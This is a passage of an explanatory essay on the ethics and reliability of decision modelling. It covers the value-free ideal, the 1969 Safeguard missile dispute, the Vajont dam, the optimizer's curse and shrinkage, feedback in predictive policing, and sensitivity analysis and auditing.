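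The philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by recommending weaker claims. Scientists who can't establish that filters save money can say that filters might, that they would under stated assumptions, or that the saving lies between two figures. They should keep hedging until the claim is beyond reasonable doubt, so that nobody needs to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Betz also argues that scientists' values should not displace the public's in political decisions. This is good advice for anyone tempted to overclaim, but too much hedging makes a claim useless. "Filters may or may not be worth the money" is true but doesn't help a health minister decide whether to buy them. To judge how much to hedge, a scientist needs some idea of what the minister needs to know.

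### When there is no probability to report

Rudner's argument depends on uncertainty about whether a hypothesis is true. It doesn't cover the choice of an objective, because an objective such as "minimise total distance" is neither true nor false. But the value judgement is more obvious in that choice, because someone who knew every fact about the bus operator's passengers would still have to choose between profit and access.

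In Jeffrey's division of labour, the objective belongs with A and R, because it specifies how good or bad each outcome is. His advice therefore implies that modellers should not choose objectives at all. That works when the client already has an objective, but clients are more likely to ask for a better bus service, and then somebody has to turn the request into a formula.

Douglas's distinction is also hard to apply to modelling. She allows values a direct role in choosing a topic to study, but not in establishing a result. A modeller who chooses an objective does both at once, since maximising access instead of profit changes the question and also where the buses run in the solution.

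Betz's method works better, because hedged claims about an optimum can be certain. For the bus operator, a modeller can say that if the poor district must have at least h hours, the largest possible profit is £5,000 minus £30 for each of those hours. This follows from the mathematics and shows the council every option at once without recommending one. With only two or three aims, this is probably the best way to leave the ethics to the user. But with six aims and five possible minimum levels for each, there are 15,625 combinations, and somebody has to decide which ones the council sees. Every plan also shares whatever the modeller fixed beforehand, so none would include the bookable minibus.

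The same method would have helped with liver allocation. The designers could have reported who would come first if the score counted five years of life, and who would if it counted more. Even with no opinion about the cap, they could have shown the committee that it mattered, but only if they had realised it was worth testing. A modeller can leave the choice between objectives to someone else, but deciding which objectives to offer is already part of the ethical work.

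Rudner acknowledged that nobody could settle by reasoning alone whether working scientists really make such judgements. For *Social, ethical, and other value judgments in health economics modelling* (2020), Harvard, Werker and Silva interviewed 22 professionals in British Columbia between February and May 2019. They found that social values influenced early modelling decisions, assumptions, trade-offs between desirable features of a model, and standards of evidence. The sample is small and comes from one Canadian province, and the researchers were looking for support for four existing philosophical arguments. The interviews are good evidence that these judgements occur in ordinary work, but they can't show how much the judgements change the results.

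### An improvement for whom?

Rudner credited earlier versions of his argument to several people, including Russell Ackoff and C. West Churchman, a founder of operations research. Churchman spent much of his career trying to put ethics at the centre of the discipline. *Operational research and ethics* (Ormerod and Ulrich, 2013) quotes his view that improving systems is "a problem of the ethics of whole systems".

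Churchman's reasoning starts from what clients pay for, which is an improvement to some part of the world. A change can improve one part by its own measure and make the rest worse. Suppose a hospital ward frees up beds by sending patients home a day earlier, but relatives have to take unpaid leave to look after them. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the relatives count, and studying the ward alone cannot settle that. He applied the same reasoning to time, asking in 1970 how far people ought to be concerned about lives beyond their own life spans.

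He persuaded few of his American colleagues at the time. British critics later added that only rich and powerful organisations could afford operations research, so analysts were mostly improving things for them.

A whole system has no natural boundary. The relatives have employers, and the employers have customers, so an analyst who took Churchman literally would never finish a study. The more practical test Ormerod and Ulrich suggest is whether the analyst could justify a judgement from the point of view of everyone who may have to live with its consequences. They also report that most writing on the ethics of operations research draws attention to values but gives little guidance on what to do when people's values conflict.

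### The missile dispute

In 1969 the US Senate debated whether to fund Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. The Nixon administration wanted it to protect America's Minuteman missiles in their silos. The proposal survived its critical vote that August by 51 to 50. Machol (1982), in *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, describes the debate as the first in which the technological arguments for such a decision were fully explored in public.

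Much of the argument concerned what share of Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise Soviet attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported Safeguard, estimated about 5 per cent, while George Rathjens, who opposed it, estimated about 25. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) points out that the calculation needed only high-school mathematics, and that the two men would have reached the same answer from the same assumptions. They differed over matters such as whether Soviet forces could retarget spare missiles within seconds to replace any that failed.

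Jeffrey's advice would have been little use to the analysts of nuclear war. Doty notes that the operations researchers of the Second World War had data from actual battles. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so the analysts had to use assumptions instead of data, and they had no good basis for giving the Senate a probability.

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. They did not belong to the society and declined to take part. The council voted eight to five to publish its committee's report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter that took the opponents' side. The report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. About ten pages were guidelines for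 the profession, and a much longer appendix criticised the opponents' testimony and largely approved of Wohlstetter's. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to President Nixon, wrote from the White House to congratulate the society and predicted that experts would in future be "considerably more careful" before congressional committees.

Many people liked the guidelines themselves. Doty, who thought the investigation improper, called them a sound statement of standards for analysts who work on contract and serve a client as an advocate. Wagner (1972) also responded favourably in *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*. Ackoff, however, passed his invitation to comment to a group of students, Noad, Prasow and colleagues (1972), who he said had "had their hackles up" since the guidelines appeared. The physicist Richard Garwin, one of the correspondents in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice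 of Operations Research* (1972), found the guidelines innocuous but focused too heavily on the relationship between analyst and client. He noted that they described an analyst who wishes to disagree publicly with a client as in a difficult ethical position, but gave no further guidance.

The investigation drew much stronger objections. Five council members, as well as Garwin and Doty, compared it to a court or judicial proceeding and complained that it had no rules or safeguards. Philip Morse, the society's first president, protested that it seemed to leave no room for honest disagreement about assumptions. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, replied that outsiders' work is open to professional criticism too. He observed that astronomers had publicly criticised Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about the solar system, although Velikovsky never claimed to be an astronomer.

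Edie was right about that, but the critics had a better objection. Supporters of Safeguard had argued mainly that the Minutemen were in danger, while opponents had argued mainly that Safeguard would not protect them. The committee examined the danger in detail but gave little attention to whether Safeguard would work. Doty explains that this was so important because Safeguard was useful only against a narrow range of attack sizes, around the 500 or so Soviet missiles that its supporters had chosen to assume. With far fewer, enough Minutemen would survive without any defence, and with more, the attackers would overwhelm Safeguard. Under the society's own guidelines, analysts were supposed to check how far their results depended on their assumptions.

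Edie answered that the committee had to limit its work somehow, and that even the limited version ran to 63 pages. This is a reasonable excuse for keeping a report short, but it does not justify a verdict on people's conduct. If a committee checks the calculations on only one of two disputed questions, it helps the side that prefers that question, even if it checks them fairly. Douglas Brooks, another correspondent, called choosing an inappropriate framework "the cardinal sin in operations research" and thought that both the debaters and the committee had committed it.

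### Rules, and the job that gets in the way

Wenstøp and Koppang (2009), in *On Operations Research, Ethics and Value Conflicts*, offer five rules for analysts whose work involves conflicting values:

- do not regard yourself as detached from the decisions that people make
- remember that good decisions need moderate emotions, which balance feeling and deliberation
- encourage people to focus on consequences
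- promote the view that the people affected matter in themselves and are not just a means to an end
- encourage fair ways of finding out what those people value.

The rule about emotions draws on neuroscience. Wenstøp and Koppang conclude that people facing a minor conflict of values tend to be too coldly rational and need more feeling, while those facing a serious one need to calm down. One way they suggest calming people is to focus on consequences, because this turns attention away from rules and virtues. But many people believe that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and an analyst who does this takes sides against them. It would also have done little for the missile debate, where both sides were already arguing about what the consequences would be.

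Unlike the value-free ideal, the rules make analysts share responsibility for what happens, but they depend on analysts noticing when a rule applies. Brocklesby (2009), in *Ethics beyond the model*, doubts that good intentions are enough. He accepts Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove's idea that ethics belongs in daily practice, then re-examines a major consulting assignment that he had led and written about in print. He argues that the social dynamics of professional work can quietly override analysts' intentions. In extreme cases analysts fall into an "ethical trap" that they may not fully recognise until afterwards. One consultant's reflection on one project can't show how common such traps are, but consultants have little reason to publicise a project's ethical failings, so cases like this may be under-reported.

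If Brocklesby is right, analysts need support from outside the project as well as good principles. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove raise the possibility of analysts taking an oath of ethical conduct, with their professional society backing them when they disclose unethical uses of their work. This would at least help the analyst in Garwin's letter, who wants to disagree publicly with a client.

### A duty to find the right purpose

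Cartwright and Ray (2023), in *Modelling Objectively*, put more responsibility on modellers than any of these proposals. They argue that when a model guides decisions that affect people's lives, everyone involved in the modelling owes those people a duty of care, and that fulfilling it means modelling objectively. By "objectively" they mean getting it right, not leaving values out. This requires finding the right purposes for the model and then the right methods for those purposes. Choosing methods includes deciding how much weight to give different kinds of error, as Rudner would have wanted.

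One of Cartwright and Ray's cases is the crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield on 15 April 1989, which killed 96 supporters (a 97th died of his injuries decades later). To relieve pressure outside the ground, police opened an exit gate, and the crowd flowed into pens that were already full. Before the match, the police had not estimated how many people the pens could safely hold, how crowds moved into them, or what would happen if they opened that gate. Some of this information was available, because an earlier crush at the ground had injured 38 people. Cartwright and Ray attribute the failure to the police having planned for crowd control when they should have planned for crowd safety. Applying the word "model" to plans that officers kept mostly in their heads stretches it, as Cartwright and Ray half admit. The mistake they describe is still familiar, because a plan can be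 excellent at preventing disorder and leave out the danger of a crush.

Their other case, the Vajont dam in Italy, involved plenty of mathematics. The electricity company SADE began building the very tall dam in the 1950s, and its engineers solved a system of 146 equations to design it. Early studies concentrated on whether the rock on either side could support the dam. For the surrounding mountains, the chief engineer relied on a rule of thumb that flaws in limestone are visible on the surface, although local people knew the slope above the reservoir for its landslides. On 9 October 1963 some 270 million cubic metres of that slope fell into the reservoir. The dam held, but a wave went over it and killed more than 2,000 people in nearby towns and villages.

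Cartwright and Ray use the Vajont case to criticise a milder proposal by Winsberg and Harvard, who hold that modellers must keep clarifying what a model is for and checking that it is adequate for that purpose. SADE's engineers could have stated their purpose perfectly clearly, and everyone in the company might have agreed with it, but the purpose would still have been incomplete. Because SADE was the client, the criticism applies equally to an analyst who leaves ethics to the client.

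However, Cartwright and Ray chose cases in which the right purpose is beyond dispute. Nobody thinks a dam should be saved by sacrificing the towns below it. But people disagree about whether a liver should go to the sickest patient or the one who would gain most, and having a duty to find the right purpose doesn't help a modeller recognise it. In such cases, the modeller's duty is better understood as looking beyond the client's instructions and telling the client what they find.

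Cartwright and Ray also hesitate to blame individuals. Concentrating on the rock beside a dam was normal practice, and neither Italian regulations nor the profession's norms required a wider geological survey, so other engineers would probably have done the same. Cartwright and Ray suspect the deeper cause is that institutions assume their own practices are correct and don't notice what other specialists, or local people, know. Their suggestion fits Brocklesby's account of how a workplace can defeat good intentions.

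By the end of 1960 a crack 2.5 kilometres long had opened on the mountain, and SADE could no longer ignore the danger. It asked Augusto Ghetti, a hydraulics professor at Padua, to find out how high it could safely fill the reservoir. This time the purpose was the right one. Ghetti built a scale model and used gravel for the landslide, but the gravel slid more slowly than the mountain eventually did. The crack outlined two masses of rock, and he tested them falling one at a time. He put the safe water level at 700 metres above sea level, which later computer simulations suggest was up to 75 metres too high.

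Cartwright and Ray are reluctant to blame Ghetti for using gravel, because scale modelling was new. They do blame him for never testing both masses together. Experts thought the two were extremely unlikely to fall together, but with so many lives at stake, it was still worth testing. Ghetti had insisted that SADE treat his figure with extreme caution, much as Betz would later recommend. But the engineers took it as a precise limit, and the water stood at about 700 metres on the night of the landslide.

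## Why do optimised plans tend to disappoint?

Ghetti's safe water level was wrong because the gravel in his model didn't behave like the mountain. But an optimised plan can disappoint even if the estimates behind it are right on average, because the estimate for the option that looks best is probably too favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Plans can also disappoint because people change their behaviour to suit the measure, or because each decision distorts the data for the next one.

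### The highest estimate wins

Suppose an organisation must choose one of several projects, each truly worth 100. Its analysts estimate each project's value separately, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 90 and 110. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average zero. The organisation picks the project with the highest estimate.

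With two projects, the higher estimate equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. In the long run, the average is 100 and the gap averages 11.3, so the higher estimate averages about 105.6. With more projects, a large overestimate becomes more likely. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures, which give these results when scaled to the example.

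| Projects compared | Average of the highest estimate | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 105.6 | 100 |
| 3 | 108.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 111.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 115.4 | 100 |

With 30 projects it would be about 120, going by a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The general proof needs neither a bell curve nor equal projects. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. The "chosen" option has the highest estimate, and the "best" option has the highest true value. Then

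V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The overestimate of the chosen option therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors sometimes change the choice.

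Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review that reports an average winning bid of $10.01 in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00. The review also covers a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

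The curse is weaker when the estimates have errors in common. If every project's estimate depends on the same fuel price forecast, a bad forecast raises or lowers all the estimates together and doesn't change their ranking. The organisation may still badly misjudge what it will get, but it is as likely to be pleasantly surprised as disappointed.

### A bad forecast or a bad choice?

Disappointment is greatest when the projects are equally valuable. Suppose instead that three projects are truly worth 90, 100 and 110, with the same errors as before. The highest estimate averages 112.2, but the organisation picks the best project only 73 per cent of the time, so the project it picks is worth 106.8 on average. The average disappointment is therefore 5.4. Smith and Winkler originally calculated the equivalent of 2.2, which is how far the highest estimate exceeds the best project's value of 110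 on average, but they corrected this in 2007.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give a general rule for this difference. The overestimate of the chosen option (5.4) equals the regret (3.2), which is the value lost by not choosing the best option, plus the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value (2.2). They tested several corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every aim. Uncorrected estimates did well at picking the winner because they used all the data for that purpose. Some corrections forecast the winner's value better when the options were similar, but corrections can also make estimates more variable, which makes it harder to tell whether the winner beats the existing option.

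The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but does not necessarily make the decision bad. If all the estimates are equally reliable, choosing the highest is still sensible. But the forecast matters when it determines whether to do anything at all. If each of the ten equal projects costs 110, an estimate of 115 seems to justify going ahead, and the organisation loses 10.

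Over many such decisions, the chosen options would fall short of their forecasts, while the rejected ones, if anybody tried them, would do slightly better than expected. In the example with ten projects, the nine rejected estimates average 98.3. Collecting four times as much data on each project would typically halve the errors and so halve the disappointment. But if the organisation spent its money on comparing more projects instead, the disappointment would grow.

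### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a judgement of what such options are usually worth, made before looking at the estimate. If both follow bell curves, the revised value is

revised value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

where σ_error is the standard deviation of the errors and σ_true is the standard deviation of the options' true values. Suppose such projects are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The errors are twice as spread out as the true values, so α is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and an estimate of 120 becomes 104. If the prior is right, the revised values are neither too high nor too low on average, even for the chosen option.

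Shrinking can also change which option ranks first. A project with an estimate of 112 and an error of 5 keeps half of its excess over 100, so it shrinks to 106 and overtakes the project that started at 120. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, although half had errors four times as large as the others. The charity with the highest estimate came from the more uncertain half 93 per cent of the time. When titotal compared the leading charity from each half, the better of the two had the higher raw estimate about 30 per cent of the time and the higher shrunken estimate 75 per cent of the time.

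The standard correction requires three numbers that are hard to know: the usual value of such options, how much they really differ, and how large the errors are. As titotal points out, nobody observes the true values directly, and the spread of the estimates mixes real differences with errors. When there is enough good evidence to separate the two, the uncertainty is usually already small. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, but it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because that estimate depends almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. Adding the standard correction would partly count that doubt twice.

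A poor prior can correct estimates too little or too much. If all ten projects are truly worth 100, a prior with a standard deviation of 5 lowers the average winning estimate from 115.4 to 103.1, which is still too high. If the projects' true values have a standard deviation of 20, an estimate of 120 should fall only to 116. An organisation that used the narrower prior would value that project at 104 and refuse to pay 110 for it, although it was probably worth more. Anyone who dislikes a project could also choose a low prior for it, much as the bus manager chose a convenient minimum.

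Companies that run thousands of experiments can estimate a prior from their own records. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) do this at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They argue that reducing every result by the same proportion cuts the largest effects too much, so their method shrinks extreme results less. With the numbers above, ordinary shrinkage reduces an estimate of 200 to 120, while theirs reduces it to about 196. That suits a company that expects an occasional big success. But an extreme estimate can also come from a mistake in the data, like the entry that made vinegar a solid food, and this method would leave such an estimate almost unchanged.

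### Portfolios

An optimiser that mixes options can exploit errors even more than one that picks a single winner. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by weighing their expected return against their risk:

maximise w·μ − (λ/2) × variance of the portfolio

Here w is the share of the money in each asset, μ is the list of expected returns, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk.

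Suppose two similar shares each have a true expected return of 6 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.9. The estimates of their returns from past data happen to be 7 and 5 per cent. For an investor with λ = 3, the formula puts 133 per cent of the money in the first share, paid for partly by short-selling the second (borrowing and selling it, hoping to buy it back more cheaply). The predicted return is 7.7 per cent, but the true expected return is still 6 per cent, and the portfolio is riskier than an equal split.

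The result is extreme because the shares rise and fall closely together. Holding one and short-selling the other is therefore less than half as risky as holding either alone (a standard deviation of about 9 per cent instead of 20), so the model's solution is a large bet on the two-point difference. If the shares were uncorrelated, the same estimates would give a much milder split of 58 and 42 per cent.

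Richard Michaud called such optimisers "estimation-error maximizers" in 1989 because they give more weight to assets whose returns the data overstate or whose risks the data understate. Philippe Jorion had already proposed a form of shrinkage in 1986, which pulls the estimated returns towards a common value. If the two estimates move halfway towards 6 per cent, the formula puts 92 per cent of the money in one share and 8 per cent in the other, which is still lopsided but no longer involves short-selling. This example doesn't show whether such rules beat an equal split on later data.

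More data would solve this problem in principle, but very slowly. If a share's annual returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of its average return after 25 years is 20/√25, or 4 points. Reducing it to one point would take 400 years of returns.

### When unlimited data isn't enough

The standard account assumes unbiased estimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) extends it to models that are systematically wrong. One of its mathematical examples can be read as the choice of a drug dose. The benefit rises steadily to 100 at 99 per cent of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line through zero, fitted to unlimited, perfect data, has a typical error of only about 6 points. Optimising with that line selects the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5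 and the true benefit is zero.

More data would give exactly the same line. Checking the result against a straight line fitted to a second set of patients wouldn't help either, because that line would have the same fault. Bastani and colleagues admit that the sudden drop is artificial, but argue that a realistic model with many variables has many more places where it can be badly wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy.

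They found 55 papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that reported gains from this sort of data-driven decision. In 53 of them, the researchers measured the gain with the same kind of model that had chosen the decision, and in 35 they used exactly the same model. Smith and Winkler had published their warning in the same journal in 2006.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated the problem of assigning refugees to American towns so that more of them find work. They designed the data so that no assignment could do better than chance. The usual method still estimated gains of around 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent that researchers had reported from real data.

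Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) defended one of the original studies, which several of them had written, in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. An American resettlement agency had assigned many refugees almost at random, so some had gone where the algorithm would have sent them. Bansak and colleagues used these matches to estimate the gain in employment. In the original data, 33.7 per cent of refugees had found work, and the old method predicted 46.9 per cent under the algorithm. The new estimates of the gain ranged from 9.6 to 20.7 percentage points, and nine of the twelve confidence intervals excluded zero. On newer data, though, one estimate was only 4.3 points, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

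The original gain was therefore probably real, but the intervals are too wide to distinguish a gain of 13 points from one of half that size. This is good evidence for one application and doesn't validate the other papers that relied on a model's own forecast.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the curse because they pulled predictions towards the average (shrinkage). Bastani and colleagues show that shrinkage can also cause it. Suppose speaking English helps refugees equally in two towns, but nearly everyone in the data went to the first. The data can't show whether English helps everywhere or only there, so a model with shrinkage may attribute the benefit partly to English in general and partly to English in the first town. It then wrongly predicts that people with little English would do better if sent to the second town. Enough data on the second town would correct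 this error.

### When people respond to the measure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply "Goodhart's law" to any measure that becomes less reliable when someone makes it a target. The liver score had a different fault, since it was a poor proxy for lifetime benefit from the start.

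In the early 2000s, for example, the government wanted English ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and it published ratings that could damage managers' careers. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that, according to inspectors, about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. Response times probably did improve somewhat, but the recorded times no longer showed by how much.

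An observer would see results bunching just inside the target, or the measure improving while other evidence about the goal stayed the same. The second symptom doesn't prove cheating. *Decision System Engineering* notes that when a process picks the best of many candidates by a proxy score, the score can keep rising after true quality has started to fall. An independent record that the managers couldn't edit might solve the ambulance problem, but collecting more response times from the same managers wouldn't, since they could make the same corrections to those.

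### When decisions make the data

A decision can change the data used to make the next one even if nobody is trying to influence the measure, as with PredPol's patrols. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* observes that people often base decisions on machine-learning predictions without considering such feedback.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and victims report 50 crimes a month in each. Patrols discover another 20 a month wherever they go, and the police send them all to the district with more recorded crime so far. If one district starts with one more recorded crime, it gets every patrol. After a year it has 840 new crimes on record and the other has 600. The police now have much more data than before, all of it accurate, but it makes one district appear to have 40 per cent more crime.

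In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this kind of feedback using PredPol's published algorithm and Oakland police records of drug crimes from 2010. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates based on a health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. When Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent patrols, it predicted crime in the same places with increasing confidence.

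The simulation applies best to crimes that police discover themselves. PredPol's makers said the commercial program did not use drug offences, and victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby. In 2018 researchers, including founders of the company, analysed arrests from an earlier randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in racial mix between arrests made with and without the program. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020.

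This kind of failure may look like success, because the police find crime where the model directs them and its predictions seem to come true. The warning sign is a gap between districts that widens in police records but not in independent evidence, such as surveys of victims. More data from the same patrols would only reinforce the model's predictions. Sending some patrols to places chosen at random would help, because the police could then compare what patrols find in each district. A resettlement agency has the same reason to leave some assignments to chance. If it sent every refugee where an algorithm recommended, its future records would contain none of the chance matches that Bansak and colleagues used to test the algorithm.

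## What can be tested before anyone acts on the result?

Sending some patrols to random places can expose a model's errors, but only after the police have started to follow it. Modellers can find other errors earlier by changing what goes into the model and seeing how the answer changes. Ghetti did some of this for the Vajont dam when he let two masses of rock slide in his scale model, but he tested them one at a time. Many modellers still test their assumptions one at a time.

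### Changing the inputs together

Suppose a town relies on two pumps to keep out floodwater, and either pump can cope with a storm alone. If both fail, the flood does £10 million of damage. If each pump fails in one storm in ten, independently of the other, both fail in one storm in a hundred, and the average damage is £100,000 a storm. An analyst who switches off one pump at a time, leaving the other working, finds no damage in either case and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter how reliable the pumps are.

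Global sensitivity analysis avoids this mistake by varying all the uncertain inputs at once. A computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. The analyst then works out how much of the spread comes from each input. A common measure for an input X and a result Y is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

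which is the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of X. For each pump, S is about 9 per cent. The other 82 per cent comes from the interaction between the pumps, which an analyst who changes one pump at a time never sees.

Varying inputs one at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed this geometrically in 2010. If a model has ten inputs and an analyst varies each separately from a central value, every combination tested lies inside a ball that fills only 0.25 per cent of the space of possible combinations.

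*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a systematic review, found that 8 of 18 papers in economics and finance varied inputs one at a time and 5 used a global method. Of 22 papers in the decision sciences, 7 varied inputs one at a time and 9 used a global method. Of these 40 papers, 36 used nonlinear models, in which the effects of changing inputs separately can be a poor guide to the effect of changing them together.

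A global analysis can also show which inputs deserve more research. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian model of land and water with 100 inputs, four of which caused most of the variation in its results.

When testing an optimisation model, the analyst should check whether changing the inputs changes the recommended plan, as well as the value of the objective. Changes in suburban earnings had a large effect on the bus company's profit, but its best plan was still 80 hours in the suburbs and 20 in the poor district. That plan would change only if a suburban hour earned less than £20. A council choosing a plan needs the £20 figure more than an accurate profit forecast.

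The analyst still has to decide which inputs are uncertain and how far each could plausibly vary. Anyone who wants a confident answer can choose narrow ranges, and running the model more times won't expose that choice.

### Auditing the question

Sensitivity auditing, which *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) first set out, extends the test to the people behind the model and the question they chose. In Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Models Are Wrong*, Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz compare it to a tax audit, because it takes place after the builders have finished, when the model is about to inform policy. Lo Piano and colleagues give a checklist of seven points, which amount to these questions:

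- Is the model larger than its task requires, or is anyone using it outside the conditions it suits?
- What does it assume, openly or silently?
- Has anyone understated the uncertainty to make the result look firm, or exaggerated it to prevent regulation?
- Which assumptions would a critic attack first?
- Can outsiders inspect the model?
- Does it address the right problem, and from more than one point of view?
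- Have the modellers done thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses?

Saltelli and Funtowicz also want auditors to ask who owns the model, what interests the owner has, and who benefits from the answer.

Some tests of a model need little mathematics. One study of food security estimated that the world could feed itself in 2050 with 438 million fewer hectares of farmland. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that estimates of today's farmland are uncertain by about 1,000 million hectares, more than twice the predicted saving. They also mention a European model of childhood obesity that outsiders cannot check because it is privately owned. In Belgium, experts and other interested people examined an estimate of what a large nuclear accident would cost. They found 30 assumptions, picked out the six most critical steps, and judged most of those too doubtful to support a plausible figure.

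An audit has no pass mark, and a company that dislikes a regulation could use the audit checklist to attack the model behind it. Lo Piano and colleagues accept this but argue that an audit at least makes opponents engage with each other's evidence. This benefit depends on the auditors examining both sides' questions, which the operations researchers who investigated the missile debate failed to do.

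### The 2020 manifesto

In June 2020, when governments were using models to decide how to respond to COVID-19, Saltelli, Bammer and 20 colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature*, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. They ask modellers and the public to mind the assumptions, the hubris, the framing, the consequences and the unknowns.

The principle about assumptions calls for global sensitivity analysis. Three of the signatories had applied it to forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate. When they varied population growth, the spread of irrigation and the mathematical relationship between the two, the estimates differed more than fivefold.

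"Hubris" refers to excessive complexity. The US Department of Energy assessed a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, using a model with 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. Regulators wanted it to predict safety for a million years, but the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Saltelli and colleagues conclude that this made the model's size irrelevant. They are right if the seepage time largely determined the result, which a global sensitivity analysis could have tested.

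The manifesto also warns that uncertainty builds up as modellers add parameters, but leaving an uncertain process out only hides the uncertainty, since the process still operates in the world. A better argument for small models is that nobody can run a model thousands of times with different inputs if each run takes days. Small models can also do surprisingly well. Lo Piano and colleagues report that a formula based only on irrigated area closely reproduces the water use that large global models calculate.

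Saltelli and colleagues illustrate framing with a model of shoreline erosion that the US Army Corps of Engineers used to support cost-benefit assessments of beach projects. The assessments could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach or how well adding sand works, and people could easily manipulate them to make a project look worthwhile.

The best-known number in the manifesto is 510,000, the deaths one model predicted in Britain if the country did nothing about the pandemic. When the modellers varied only one parameter, they got a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Saltelli and colleagues object that quoting 510,000 suggests more certainty than the model could support. The objection is fair, but even 410,000 deaths would have been a strong reason to act, so quoting the range would probably not have changed the decision to act. The range would have mattered more to a hospital deciding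 how many beds to add.

The manifesto's last principle recommends following the example of Anthony Fauci, the American epidemiologist, who told a politician that there was "no number-answer" to a question. People can still act without a number, but they have to defend the decision themselves instead of attributing it to a model.

### The critics and a reply

The Open University of Catalonia (UOC, 2020) reports that a few professionals criticised the manifesto and that Saltelli had expected many more to do so. The earlier checklist by Saltelli and Funtowicz had drawn a more detailed response in the *Forum* of Issues in Science and Technology (2014).

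The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth called it "absurd" to ask that interested parties be able to replicate a weather forecast, which takes some of the world's largest supercomputers. Weather models are extremely complex, yet six-day forecasts had become as reliable as three-day forecasts were in the 1970s. People trust forecasts because forecasters compare them with the weather every day. In the magazine's summer *Forum* (2014), Miles Parker and Mike Bithell of Cambridge proposed an eighth rule, "Test models against data". The 2020 manifesto praises weather forecasting for the same reason. But nobody can test a plan's predicted results in time if they will take decades to appear, as Trenberth acknowledged is true of climate projections. Checking the assumptions then matters much more.

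Tamsin Edwards, who studies uncertainty in environmental models, also objected that sensitivity analysis usually varies the numbers in a model's equations, but the equations themselves may be wrong or leave out a process. Climate researchers had begun to estimate this structural uncertainty. *Whether environmental modellers are wrong*, the version of the letter on Edwards's PLOS blog, cites the official British climate projections of 2009 as an example. Edwards also thought it unfair to suspect political motives whenever an assessment of uncertainty is incomplete, because modellers may lack computing power, staff or imagination. Such accusations could make them even less willing to admit how uncertain their results are.

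*Climate Models as Economic Guides*, by Saltelli and three co-authors (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), disputed the same British projections without naming Edwards. The projections had estimated structural errors by comparing one model with models from other institutes. The article objected that all these models rely on similar approximations and data, so they may share the same errors, and the differences between them don't necessarily show how far they are from the truth. The projections' own report described its estimate as a likely lower bound. The objection is a strong reply to the claim that researchers can measure structural uncertainty fully, but a lower bound is still more useful than no estimate. The article also doesn't answer the complaint about motives.

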